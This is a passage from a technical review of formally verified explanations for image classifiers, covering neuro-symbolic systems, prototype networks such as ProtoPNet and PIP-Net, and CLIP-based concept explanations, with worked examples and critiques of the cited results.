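Here the left side is 0 and the right side is 5, so the answer is "no". The leading digits guarantee this, because a₁ = 0 makes the first number at most 3 and b₁ = 1 makes the second at least 4. Neither digit is enough alone. The answer would be "yes" for 3 and 0, which are possible if only a₁ is fixed, and for 7 and 4, which are possible if only b₁ is fixed.

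The other four minimal explanations have three digits each: {a₁, a₂, a₃}, {a₁, a₂, b₃}, {b₁, a₂, a₃} and {b₁, a₂, b₃}. For instance, {a₁, a₂, a₃} is enough because it fixes the first number at 000, which cannot be greater than any second number. Paul and colleagues use a solver that finds a smallest set, so they obtain {a₁, b₁}.

The second stage explains why the network classifies the first image as 0 and the fourth as 1. The verifier Marabou runs the deletion procedure separately on each of these two 784-pixel images. The other four images, 3,136 pixels in total, are free to vary from the start.

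The combined explanation is sufficient because keeping the chosen pixels fixed guarantees that the network still classifies a₁ as 0 and b₁ as 1, and those two values guarantee that the program returns "no" whatever the other digits are. This holds as long as the program receives only the symbols, as it does in the paper's definition. Scallop, the language Paul and colleagues use for their programs, can also reason with probabilities. A system that based its decisions on probabilities would need a proof about them, as in the driving example.

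### What the experiments found

Paul and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task: comparing binary numbers, checking whether a string of handwritten digits fits a pattern, and finding the shortest path through a Pacman grid. The digit network has two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and the grid network has one hidden layer of 128. The table covers five of their six tasks. The verified explanations hold for all possible pixel values.

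| Task | Images explained, on average | Pixels in explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two 3-digit numbers | 2.5 of 6 | 1,413 of 4,704 | 2 min 4 s |
| Pattern 1, 6 digits | 1.4 of 6 | 571 of 4,704 | 50 s |
| Pattern 1, 8 digits | 1.3 of 8 | 885 of 6,272 | 1 min 3 s |
| Pattern 2, 10 digits | 3.1 of 10 | 1,422 of 7,840 | 2 min 42 s |
| Pacman grid | 4.4 of 25 cells | 1,617 of 10,000 | 8 min 13 s |

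Most of the saving comes from the program. Pattern 1, for example, requires a string to start with 1, contain two consecutive 1s and end with 0. A string that starts with 0 fails whatever follows, so its explanation needs only one image. Within the images that remain, the explanations still contain more than half of the pixels on average, and about 90% in the Pacman grid. Splitting the system therefore removes whole images from the explanation but leaves the familiar problem of long pixel lists inside the others. Restricting the changes to ε = 0.3, or 0.2 for Pacman, shortened the lists, for instance from 1,413 pixels to 932 in the first task and from 1,617 to 1,033 in the last. (The paper's percentages do not always agree with its pixel counts. It gives 23% for the first task, where 1,413 of 4,704 is 30%.)

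Paul and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks to do each task without a program. These were less accurate on test data than the neuro-symbolic systems, scoring 98.5% against 99.9% on the first task and 89% against 100% on Pacman. They were also too large for Marabou, so the researchers used SHAP importance scores for the comparison. The resulting explanations cover about 57% of the pixels in the digit tasks and 70% in Pacman. When the researchers applied SHAP to the neuro-symbolic system as a single black box, it selected only 430 pixels in the first task, but they were scattered over all six images.

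Paul and colleagues take these results as evidence for the hierarchical approach. The results show that a small network with a program is easier to explain formally than a large network without one. They are weaker evidence for the two-stage method itself, because SHAP's sets come with no guarantee and their sizes are not comparable with those of proven explanations. A direct test would run the deletion procedure on all the pixels of the neuro-symbolic system at once and compare the running time and explanation size with those of the two-stage method.

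The proofs also don't depend on what the symbols mean to a person. The digit network learns only from whether the program's final answer is right. This kind of training can give symbols unintended meanings without invalidating any proof.

### Whether the combined explanation is minimal

Paul and colleagues require the images to be independent, so that any image can appear in any position whatever the others are. They state that if the set of symbols and each set of pixels are minimal, the combined explanation is minimal too. They remark briefly that this follows from independence, which is true when the network has only two labels to choose from, but not in general.

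With two labels, removing one pixel from the part of the explanation that belongs to image j lets some version of that image get the other label, because that part was minimal. The set of symbols was also minimal, so freeing symbol j must allow some combination of symbols that changes the decision. Symbol j has its other value in that combination, since otherwise the original set would not have been sufficient. The images outside the explanation are free, so they can supply whatever other symbols the combination needs. The whole system therefore has a counterexample, so the pixel was necessary.

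With more labels, the value that symbol j changes to may not be one that affects the decision. Suppose the network reads a single digit and the program returns "yes" if the digit is at least 5. The network sees two pixels, p and q, each 0 or 1:

| p | q | Network's reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | no |

The image to explain has p = 0 and q = 1, and the network classifies it as a 7. The digit is the only symbol, and it must be fixed because a digit less than 5 would change the answer. Guaranteeing a 7 requires fixing both pixels, because changing p gives a 9 and changing q gives a 3. The hierarchical explanation is therefore {p, q}. But fixing q alone guarantees a "yes", because the digit can then only be 7 or 9. The combined explanation is therefore not minimal, even though each stage produced a minimal one.

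The five digit tasks in the experiments use only 0 and 1, so this problem doesn't affect them. The Pacman network chooses between four labels (empty, ghost, actor and flag), so its explanations may contain such unnecessary pixels. The Pacman puzzle also fits the independence assumption poorly, because each grid has exactly one actor and one flag. An explanation of why the path has at least five steps can leave most cells free only if none of them can become a second flag.

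Limiting the changes to a distance ε can break minimality even with two labels. In the comparison of 000 with 101, suppose the network misreads a₁ as 1. The first number becomes 100, or 4, which is still not greater than 5, so the answer changes only if the network also misreads another digit, such as a₂. This can happen when changes are unlimited, because the image of a₂ can become a 1. If ε is too small for the network to misread any of the four omitted digits, the explanation needs no pixels from a₁ as long as the pixels that guarantee b₁ stay fixed. The two-stage method would still include pixels from a₁ if the network could misread a₁ within ε.

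The combined explanation may also stop being minimal when the networks share inputs. In the driving system of Manginas and colleagues, both networks take the same dashcam image as input, so a pixel can affect several symbols. The combined explanation remains sufficient, because holding extra pixels fixed never weakens a guarantee. But suppose one network outputs x₁, another outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and the program requires both outputs to be 1. At the input (1,1), the first output needs x₁, and {x₂} is a valid minimal explanation of the second. The combined explanation is then {x₁, x₂}, although fixing x₁ alone guarantees both outputs.

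The example with the digit 7 is easy to repair because the program needs only a digit from 5 to 9. The pixel stage can target that range instead, as in the inflated explanations of Izza and colleagues. The verifier then checks whether any permitted image is read as a digit from 0 to 4, and it finds {q}. With several images, however, some unnecessary pixels can remain. Suppose the program requires two digits to add up to at least 10, and the inflated explanation requires each to be at least 5. If the pixels held fixed in the second image guarantee a 7 or a 9, the first digit only needs to be at least 3, so pixels that rule out a 4 are unnecessary.

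A more general repair is to rerun the deletion procedure on the combined explanation, this time checking the final decision. Each query must then cover the network and the program together. Manginas and colleagues show how to do this for probabilistic rules by converting the rules into additions, subtractions and multiplications and attaching them to the end of the network. Computing exact bounds on the rules' output can require checking all 2ⁿ combinations of the lowest and highest probabilities for n symbols, so they use looser bounds that are faster to compute. In a test that adds five handwritten digits, with ε = 0.001, they proved the answer stable in 76.7% of cases with the loose bounds and 78.3% with exact bounds on the rules.

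Manginas and colleagues tested the driving system's robustness and did not compute explanations. Each query took about 0.09 seconds, so one query for each of an image's 76,800 pixels would take about two hours. The loose bounds are a greater obstacle. With every pixel free to vary, Manginas and colleagues proved the result stable for 97% of images at ε = 0.00001, 6% at ε = 0.0005 and none at ε = 0.001. A deletion pass with such bounds could therefore keep many pixels that the decision does not need.

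## Learned prototypes as units

A prototype network learns its higher-level units from training images, whereas the symbols in a neuro-symbolic system are chosen by its designers. Each unit is a prototype, a stored internal representation of one patch of a training image, and the network classifies a new image by measuring how closely its patches resemble the stored ones. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet. Given a photograph of a woodpecker, ProtoPNet might match the head to a stored woodpecker head and the wing to a stored woodpecker wing. The network uses these comparisons to reach its decision, so a proof can cover the comparisons without covering the encoder that produces the representations.

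### How a ProtoPNet classifies an image

The encoder is a standard image network that turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Researchers call this list a patch, because it corresponds roughly to one area of the photograph. A prototype is a list of the same length. The head measures the distance d between every patch and every prototype, and converts it to a similarity:

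similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, not a limit on changes to the input. The similarity is high when a patch is very close to the prototype, and it approaches zero as the distance grows. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch in the image. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow activates a prototype of that species' head at 3.954 and a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head at 1.447. Each class score is a weighted sum of all the activations, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

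Training has three stages. The first trains the encoder and the prototypes together, with a fixed weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. This stage rewards the network when an image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class and no patch close to the prototypes of other classes. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so users can be shown a picture of each prototype. The third stage adjusts the weights and pushes those between prototypes and other classes towards zero. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for the 200 species in the bird dataset CUB200. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same encoders without prototypes, and it rose with two of the six encoders.

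### Why the most activated prototypes may not be enough

The usual explanation shows the user a fixed number of prototypes, starting with the most activated, rather than all 2,000 activations. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong, using a small penguin classifier with two classes, emperor and royal, and five prototypes. The names in the table are there to help the reader, and the network neither receives nor produces them.

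| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Worst case if only 4 is reported | Worst case if 4 and 2 are reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 2, emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 3, black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 4, royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 5, royal crests | 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Emperor score** | 47 | | | 216 | 81 |
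| **Royal score** | 115 | | | 120 | 95 |

The network labels the image "royal" by 115 to 47. An explanation that shows only the top prototype gives the royal beak's activation, 8, and implies that no other prototype's activation is higher. But the activations [6,7,1,8,2] also fit, and with them "emperor" wins by 137 to 115. In the table's worst case, every prototype that favours "emperor" is at 8, the royal crests are at 0, and "emperor" wins by 96.

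Suppose the explanation also reports prototype 2, which has an activation of 3. Prototypes are listed in decreasing order of activation, so the remaining three can each have an activation of at most 3. In the worst case, the emperor score is 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and the royal score is 15 + 80 = 95. "Emperor" still trails by 14, so prototypes 4 and 2 are enough to guarantee the label.

The proof depends on the upper limit of 3 for the unreported prototypes. If they could all rise to 8, "emperor" would win again, even with prototypes 4 and 2 fixed. The explanation is therefore a sufficient condition that holds the reported prototypes at their present values and limits all the others. In this example, the limit makes fixing the second prototype unnecessary, because the worst case would set the emperor neck patch to 3 anyway. The statement "the royal beak is at least 8 and everything else is at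 most 3.6" is also sufficient, and it covers more images.

### Abductive latent explanations

Soria and colleagues call this kind of explanation an abductive latent explanation, where "latent" refers to a network's internal representations. It consists of facts about the input's representation, namely activations of prototypes or distances between patches and prototypes. These facts, together with a rule for interpreting them, form a condition that must guarantee the label. The guarantee covers every input that meets the condition, however much it differs from the original image, because the head receives only the representation and the general proof for such networks applies.

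The condition can be very narrow, however, because it specifies exact values, and hardly any other photograph will match 200 activations exactly. Widening the values into ranges, as Izza and colleagues do for ordinary features, would make the guarantee cover more photographs. The statement about penguins, with "at least 8" and "at most 3.6", is an example of a condition that uses ranges.

An explanation is only useful if it limits the activations it leaves out, and Soria and colleagues calculate these limits in three ways. The top-k method, used in the penguin example, reports the k highest activations, and every other activation must lie between zero and the lowest reported one.

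The other two methods use a smaller unit, a pair consisting of one patch and one prototype, and report the distance between them. This distance also restricts how far the patch can be from other prototypes. For a patch z and prototypes A and B, the triangle inequality gives

|d(z,A) − d(A,B)| ≤ d(z,B) ≤ d(z,A) + d(A,B).

If z is at distance 1 from A, and A and B are 5 apart, z must be between 4 and 6 away from B. Its similarity to A is 0.69, and its similarity to B must be between 0.03 and 0.06. The distance between A and B is part of the trained network, so the explanation does not need to report it. When several pairs involve the same patch, the method uses the tightest limit. It then takes the highest limit over all patches, since an activation is the highest similarity to any patch. A patch with no reported distance could coincide with any prototype, so an explanation generally needs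 at least one pair for each patch.

The third method combines distances. If the patch's distance to one prototype is known, the patch lies on a sphere around that prototype (a hypersphere, in more than three dimensions). If its distances to two prototypes are known, it lies where two such spheres meet, and the method encloses this intersection in a smaller ball. Suppose the prototypes are 5 apart and the patch is 3 from the first and 4 from the second. The three points form a right-angled triangle, so the patch is 2.4 from the point that lies on the line between the prototypes, 1.8 from the first. If a third prototype is 10 from that point, it must be between 7.6 and 12.4 from the patch. Each further distance shrinks the ball or leaves its size unchanged.

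The published formula for the centre of the ball is wrong in some cases. It always moves from the first prototype towards the second, but the centre lies on the far side of the first prototype whenever r₂² > r₁² + d², where r₁ and r₂ are the patch's distances to the first and second prototypes and d is the distance between the prototypes. With r₁ = 3, d = 3 and r₂² = 28.8, the centre should be 1.8 behind the first prototype, but the formula puts it 1.8 in front. The patch is then outside the ball that is supposed to contain it, so an explanation based on that ball might not be sufficient. The signed offset (r₁² − r₂² + d²)/(2d), measured from the first prototype towards the second, gives the right position in both cases.

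### The check and the two passes

To check a candidate explanation, the algorithm compares the predicted class with each rival class in turn. It sets each prototype's activation to its upper limit if the prototype has a larger weight for the rival than for the predicted class, and to its lower limit if the reverse is true, as in the penguin table. Because class scores are weighted sums, no other activations within the limits would improve the rival's score relative to the predicted class's. If the predicted class still scores higher in every comparison, the explanation is sufficient. The check uses only arithmetic and does not call a verifier.

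For top-k explanations, the algorithm adds prototypes in order of activation until the check succeeds. For explanations made of pairs, it makes two passes. The forward pass adds pairs one at a time and recalculates the limits after each addition. It either picks the closest pair not yet in the explanation or takes the patches in turn so that none is neglected. Once the check succeeds, the backward pass applies the deletion procedure to the pairs, using the same check. The number of steps grows with the square of the explanation's length, which is slow for long explanations but much faster than a verifier's exponential worst case.

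### Minimal only relative to the limits

An explanation is minimal only if, for each pair it keeps, there is a counterexample in which the explanation fails without that pair. The backward pass doesn't search for counterexamples. It keeps a pair if the calculated limits no longer rule out a rival class once the pair is removed. Because those limits may allow cases that cannot occur, the resulting explanation may not be minimal.

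A case with one patch on a line illustrates this. Prototype A is at 0 and the patch is 5 away from it, so the patch is at 5 or −5. The rival class has prototypes B at 5 and C at −5. The triangle inequality allows the patch to be at distance 0 from B or from C. The check therefore gives the rival the full activation of both, although the patch cannot be at both points. If the predicted class loses in this impossible case, the algorithm keeps another pair to rule it out, whether or not the decision needs that pair.

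The pairs it keeps are therefore comparable to the pixels that De Palma and colleagues mark as unknown, and the explanation remains sufficient. Rounding can also make the explanation longer. Soria and colleagues found that standard software makes noticeable errors when calculating distances, and they sometimes widened the limits to compensate.

A top-k explanation is the shortest list, starting from the highest activation, that passes the check, but a shorter explanation may still exist. The check covers even combinations of activations that no image produces, so it may reject a shorter list that holds for every real image. The fixed order also excludes other kinds of statement, such as one that names only the royal beak and sets a limit for the rest.

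### Hundreds of prototypes, thousands of pairs

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of prototypes in the top-k explanations and the average number of pairs in the explanations that use the triangle inequality. The averages for pairs come from five images per class, except for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and grid | Prototypes, all images | Correct / misclassified | Pairs, all images | Correct / misclassified |
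|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4×4 | 8.8 | 8.8 / – | 6.2 | 6.2 / – |
| CIFAR-10, 1×1 | 41 | 37 / 62 | 8.7 | 6.6 / 19 |
| CIFAR-100, 1×1 | 897 | 868 / 941 | 323 | 277 / 394 |
| Oxford Flowers, 4×4 | 288 | 194 / 526 | 547 | 395 / 974 |
| Oxford Pets, 7×7 | 78 | 68 / 123 | 3,755 | 749 / 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars, 7×7 | 25 | 12 / 141 | 5,072 | 992 / 31,634 |
| CUB200, 7×7 | 239 | 217 / 352 | 10,653 | 671 / 98,000 |

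The hypersphere method averaged 20 pairs on CIFAR-10, 673 on CIFAR-100 and 675 on MNIST, and exceeded a two-day limit on the other four datasets. The 6.2 pairs for MNIST are puzzling, because a 4-by-4 grid has 16 patches and each should need at least one pair.

The two units are hard to compare because a top-k explanation that gives an activation of 8 also implies that none of the 49 patches has a higher similarity to that prototype. Soria and colleagues therefore multiply the number of prototypes by the number of patches, which turns 239 into about 11,700. By that count, explanations made of pairs are much smaller for correctly classified birds, at 671. But a reader would still have to look at only 239 numbers in the top-k explanation, compared with 671 in the one made of pairs.

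For misclassified birds, the explanations contain all 98,000 pairs of a patch and a prototype (49 patches × 2,000 prototypes), so a user cannot learn from them which comparisons mattered. Explanations for misclassified pets also contain every pair, 18,130 in total (49 patches × 370 prototypes). This is probably because the predicted class tends to win by a small margin on misclassified images, which leaves little room for unreported activations to vary. Soria and colleagues suggest that the size of an explanation could serve as a warning that the network is unsure. The gap between the two highest class scores might give the same warning with no extra computation, but the experiments do not compare the two.

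Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of these networks' usual explanations are misleading, because explanations need more than ten prototypes on average for every dataset except MNIST. But an average can't establish "nearly all". The average for correctly classified cars is only 12.3, so many individual explanations may need ten or fewer. An earlier workshop paper by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, gives stronger evidence. It reports that the ten most activated prototypes were never enough for a CUB200 network with 68% accuracy, and that the network's explanations needed 427 prototypes on average.

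The word "misleading" is also stronger than the evidence supports. When the check fails for the top ten prototypes, some combination of activations within the limits would change the label. That combination sets every unreported prototype of the predicted species to zero and raises prototypes that favour the rival to the level of the tenth on the list. Perhaps no photograph of a bird produces such activations. The experiments show that the top ten do not prove the decision. Showing that they mislead would require an image that matches the explanation and gets another label.

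### Other prototype networks

Later designs measure similarity in other ways. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, August 2026) extends the method to several of them.

TesNet compares directions instead of positions, using the cosine of the angle between a patch and a prototype. The angle obeys the triangle inequality, although cosine similarity does not. If a patch is 30° from prototype A, and A is 80° from B, the patch is between 50° and 110° from B, so its cosine similarity to B is between −0.34 and 0.64. Circular caps on a sphere replace the intersecting hyperspheres, with a formula that allows the centre to lie on either side of the first prototype.

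Gaussian networks give each prototype a width as well as a position. The method converts their similarities to ordinary distances, applies the hypersphere calculation and converts the results back. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, and most of them serve five classes, according to *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021). It computes each prototype's activation as the highest similarity to any patch minus the average over all patches, which favours features that appear in one place over those spread across the background. Subtracting a lower limit on the average from an upper limit on the highest similarity therefore gives an upper limit on the activation.

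*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) makes such limits especially easy to calculate. Each patch's scores across all the prototypes sum to 1, so if an explanation lists scores of 0.7 and 0.2 for a patch, no other prototype can score more than 0.1 there. The weights connecting prototypes to classes are never negative and most are zero, so each prototype influences few classes.

A second method for PIP-Net uses these weights. It first reports every prototype with a non-zero weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's score. Suppose the score is 4.5 and a rival class has weights of 3 and 2 on two unreported prototypes. No activation can exceed 1, so the rival's score could be as high as 5. If the prototype with weight 3 has an activation of 0.1, reporting it lowers the rival's maximum to 0.3 + 2 = 2.3, which is below 4.5 and proves the decision.

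The results for CUB200 were as follows.

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in top-k explanation | Explanations made of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 1,950 (triangle); 1,349 (hyperspheres) |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 893 (triangle); 272 (hyperspheres) |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 0.2% of all pairs |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | timed out |
| Gaussian | 81.4% | 95 | timed out |

Top-k explanations took about two seconds or less on every network. For ProtoPNet, the hypersphere method took 41 minutes per image on average.

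PIP-Net's explanations average 18 prototypes, making them the first on this dataset that a person could plausibly read through. The standard deviation is 38, so some explanations are several times longer. On the other two datasets, PIP-Net's shortest explanations averaged 103 prototypes for flowers and 30 for pets. TesNet's explanations for pets were smaller, at about 16 of 370 prototypes based on the percentages Soria and colleagues report, although they write that PIP-Net has the smallest explanations on every dataset.

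They attribute PIP-Net's short explanations to its sparse, non-negative weights. This is plausible, because an unreported prototype can do little to change the prediction if it has no influence on most classes. However, the networks also differ in their number of prototypes, their grids and their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights. To allow for such differences, Soria and colleagues recommend comparing explanations as a percentage of the largest possible size. That measure favours networks with more possible pairs. For example, a PIP-Net explanation of a flower can contain 250 pairs, which is only 0.2% of all possible pairs.

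### Are prototype networks interpretable by design?

In the 2025 paper, Soria and colleagues argue that the length of their explanations is a finding about the networks, not a limitation of the method. If a decision depends on hundreds of activations, showing only ten makes it look simpler than it is. They concede that explanations this long are probably not interpretable, and the workshop paper says it would be "dishonest" to claim otherwise. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, including ProtoPNet co-author Cynthia Rudin, reach a similar view without formal proofs. Their paper, *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, describes these networks as hard to comprehend because they contain so many prototypes.

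The length also depends on the method. For the same ProtoPNet and flower dataset, the 2026 experiments needed 5,273 pairs with the triangle inequality and 675 with hyperspheres. Even the smaller number is only an upper bound on what a decision needs, because the algorithm keeps pairs to exclude impossible cases. The sizes would support a firm conclusion about the networks if each retained unit came with an image that changes the label.

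Chen and colleagues' original claim that ProtoPNet really uses the comparisons it displays also holds in part. The network does use them, and someone who looks at all the activations and weights can recalculate the decision exactly. The formal results call into question whether a short extract from those activations and weights is enough to explain the decision.

Some network designs could make a short extract sufficient to guarantee the label. The network in *ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) needs only one activated prototype to classify an image. If it always assigns the class of the most similar prototype, naming that prototype and stating that all others are less similar guarantees the label. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree that tests whether each part is present. If each test has a definite yes or no answer, the answers along one path also guarantee the label.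 Soria and colleagues' experiments included neither network.

Even a short explanation would leave unclear what its prototypes mean. Soria and colleagues acknowledge that prototypes have no direct link to human concepts, and they add in their workshop paper that the explanations rest on the assumption that the encoder represents the image properly. The proof concerns distances to a stored list of numbers, and a person names that list "royal beak" after looking at a picture of a training patch.

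A prototype's picture may not show what the prototype means. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on these networks and found that a match does not reveal whether the network responded to colour, shape or texture. The rectangle shown to the user often includes several features, and the network may rely on a different region from the one highlighted. PIP-Net is trained to make each prototype correspond to one visual idea, but *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that PIP-Net users often encounter prototypes without a clear meaning. So the network with the shortest formal explanations on CUB200 can still produce units that people struggle to name.

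Units of this kind can nevertheless reveal a fault. Elhadri and colleagues describe a PIP-Net for skin lesions that learned a prototype for coloured patches, which appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. A doctor who saw this prototype in an explanation would have good reason to distrust the diagnosis, and a proof that the prototype helped to guarantee the label would strengthen that reason. But the doctor would have to recognise the coloured patches in the picture, since the proof identifies the prototype only by its number.

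## Named concepts as units

People have to name prototypes afterwards from pictures, but Canizales and colleagues start with a list of words, such as "wheel", "harbour" and "forest". They look for a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to each word. They then apply the definitions of minimal and contrastive explanations to these words to produce concept-based abductive and contrastive explanations, so an explanation for the label "ship" can be as short as {harbour}.

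### From a word to a direction

One can picture an internal representation as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The method relies on the hypothesis that a property corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the more of the property an image has, the further its arrow extends in that direction. Finding the direction usually takes labelled pictures with and without the property. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, makes the labels unnecessary because its image encoder and text encoder produce arrows in the same space.

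Canizales and colleagues insert each word into about 70 caption templates, such as "a photo of a {}" and "a sketch of the {}", and average the text encoder's outputs to get one vector per word. Image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions of CLIP's space, so the researchers subtract the average image vector from each image's vector and the average text vector from each word's vector. The strength of a concept in an image is then the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the word's vector. A typical car photograph, for example, has a negative strength for "flight", which the explanations write as flight(−).

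Other networks have their own representation spaces, so the method translates a representation z into CLIP's space with a linear map Wz + d, fitted so that the translation of each training image is as close as possible to CLIP's own representation of it. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) showed that such maps work surprisingly well even between very different models. Some translated networks could classify images from the class names alone, at times more accurately than CLIP. Canizales and colleagues fit a second linear map from CLIP's space back to the network's. They translate an image's representation into CLIP's space, erase some concepts there, translate the result back and run the network's head on it.

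The round trip loses information. Canizales and colleagues measured the loss with concept detectors trained in each network's own space. For one set of images, the strength of the concept "horns" fell from 0.77 to 0.65 in ResNet18 and from 0.99 to 0.44 in VGG19. VGG19's representation has 4,096 numbers, compared with 512 in CLIP's.

### Three ways to erase a concept

Ideally, erasing a concept would set its strength to zero and leave every other concept as it was. Canizales and colleagues compare three methods.

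Ortho, the paper's own method, makes the smallest change to a vector that brings the erased concepts' scores to zero and preserves the scores of the rest. A concept's score is the dot product of the vector and the concept's direction. Suppose the vector is (2, 1), "sea" has the direction (1, 0) and "boat" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so both concepts score 2. Removing the part of the vector that points towards "sea" would leave (0, 1), which also cuts the score of "boat" to 0.8. Ortho returns (0, 2.5), where "sea" scores 0 and "boat" still scores 2.

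SPLiCE approximates an image's CLIP embedding as a weighted sum of as few named concepts as possible, for example 0.6 × truck + 0.3 × road + 0.1 × sky. It erases "road" by dropping that term. The sum differs slightly from the original embedding even when nothing is erased.

LEACE uses 500 training images to learn a transformation that gives images with a concept and images without it the same average representation, and no linear classifier can then separate the two groups. This holds for the groups as a whole, but a single image may keep some of the concept. LEACE is also slow because each new set of concepts needs a new calculation.

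Erasing a concept in CLIP's space does not fully erase it from the network. Erasing "horns" and translating back lowered the concept's strength in ResNet18 only from 0.65 to 0.42. In a test on pictures with wheels, the strength of "wheels" fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when "wheels" was erased, and to 0.84 when "ears" was erased instead. Canizales and colleagues count an erasure as successful if the strength falls at all, which is a weak criterion because erasing an unrelated word also lowers the strength.

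### What "for all" covers

Let v be the image, g the encoder, h the head and c the label. A pattern b gives each of the n concepts a 1 if it stays and a 0 if it goes. A set S of concepts is sufficient if

for every b in {0,1}ⁿ: if bᵢ = 1 for all i in S, then h(erase(g(v), b)) = c.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set C such that

there is a b in {0,1}ⁿ with bᵢ = 1 for all i outside C, and h(erase(g(v), b)) ≠ c.

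The guarantee covers only these erasures from one image's representation. It does not cover other images, even ones with the same concepts, or versions of the representation in which a concept is stronger, or weaker but still present.

For example, suppose a head returns "ship" when a score reaches 1. In one image, "harbour" adds 1.2 to the score, "sea" adds 0.3 and "velvet" subtracts 0.4, for a total of 1.1. With "harbour" kept, there are four patterns to check:

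| Sea | Velvet | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| erased | erased | 1.2 | ship |
| kept | erased | 1.5 | ship |
| erased | kept | 0.8 | not ship |
| kept | kept | 1.1 | ship |

{harbour} is not sufficient, because the label in the third row is not "ship". {harbour, sea} is sufficient, because the label is "ship" in both rows that keep "sea". But a representation has a part that none of the listed concepts describe. If a second image has the same three concepts at the same strengths, but this part subtracts 0.3 from its score, the score is 0.8 and the label changes. The explanation {harbour, sea} is therefore correct for the first image but does not guarantee the label of the second.

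### One check in place of 2ⁿ

With 300 concepts and ten of them in S, the definition covers 2²⁹⁰ patterns of erased concepts. Canizales and colleagues need to check only one because they assume that the head is monotonic, meaning that if an edited representation has the original label, restoring an erased concept never changes that label. They can then erase every concept outside S and run the head once. If the label stays the same, the assumption implies that it also stays the same for every other permitted pattern, since restoring concepts one at a time can produce any of them.

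The ship example violates the assumption because erasing both "sea" and "velvet" leaves the label at "ship", but then restoring "velvet" changes it. The single check covers only the first row of the table, so it would wrongly accept {harbour}.

To see how often this happens, Canizales and colleagues took the 50 most widely shared explanations for each group of images. For five random images per explanation, they restored ten random concepts one by one and checked the label each time. The table shows how often the label stayed the same for sufficient sets, using Ortho.

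| Network | Correctly classified images | Misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.8% (deer) | – |
| ResNet18, photographs | 72.2% (cars) | 65.5% (trucks) |
| ResNet18, satellite images | 70.9% (annual crops) | 52.5% (rivers labelled as annual crops) |
| VGG19, photographs | 75.3% (cats) | – |
| VGG19, satellite images | 98.9% (annual crops) | 99.1% (lakes labelled as pasture) |

Canizales and colleagues conclude that sufficiency holds for the great majority of nearby patterns, which is a generous reading of 52.5%. The share of explanations that are truly sufficient could be much lower than the percentages suggest, because one failure disproves a set. For the cars, 250 runs of ten checks produced about 695 failures, which could have affected anywhere from 70 to all 250 runs, depending on how they were distributed. However, they deliberately tested patterns with few restored concepts,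 where the representation is furthest from the original and failures are most likely. Random patterns from the whole range would have given higher percentages.

Ortho seems not to need the monotonicity assumption. Each concept it erases shifts the representation by a fixed amount, whichever other concepts it erases. The map back to the network is linear, and so is the final layer, which serves as the head in these experiments. Unless some step rescales the edited representation, the gap between the winning score and a rival's is therefore a sum with one term per concept, as in the ship example. The pattern that makes this gap smallest erases exactly those free concepts whose removal narrows it. One sum per rival class would then cover all 2ⁿ patterns.

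*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) applies a check of this kind to a network's last hidden layer. Its units are the layer's 512 neurons, which it calls concepts although they have no names. The network's design keeps each neuron's value between 0 and 1 for any image. To test each rival class, the method holds the chosen neurons fixed and sets the others to the values that most favour the rival, as Soria and colleagues do with prototype activations. Because the range holds for every image, the proof covers all images with the same values for the chosen neurons. Erasing concepts from one image cannot provide this guarantee.

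The explanations are long, however. For a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and birds, they contained on average between 354 and 434 of the 512 neurons, depending on the order in which neurons were removed. Hoarau and colleagues turn the chosen neurons into a heatmap of the image so that people can read the explanations. The guarantee covers the neurons but not the highlighted pixels, because a standard attribution method without guarantees produces the heatmap.

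### Why contrastive explanations do not need the assumption

Suppose C is a minimal contrastive explanation under the full definition. Then some pattern that erases only concepts from C changes the label. If that pattern erased only part of C, that part would be a smaller contrastive set and C would not be minimal, so the pattern must erase all of C. Checking only the pattern that erases the whole set, for C and each of its subsets, therefore finds the same explanations as the full definition.

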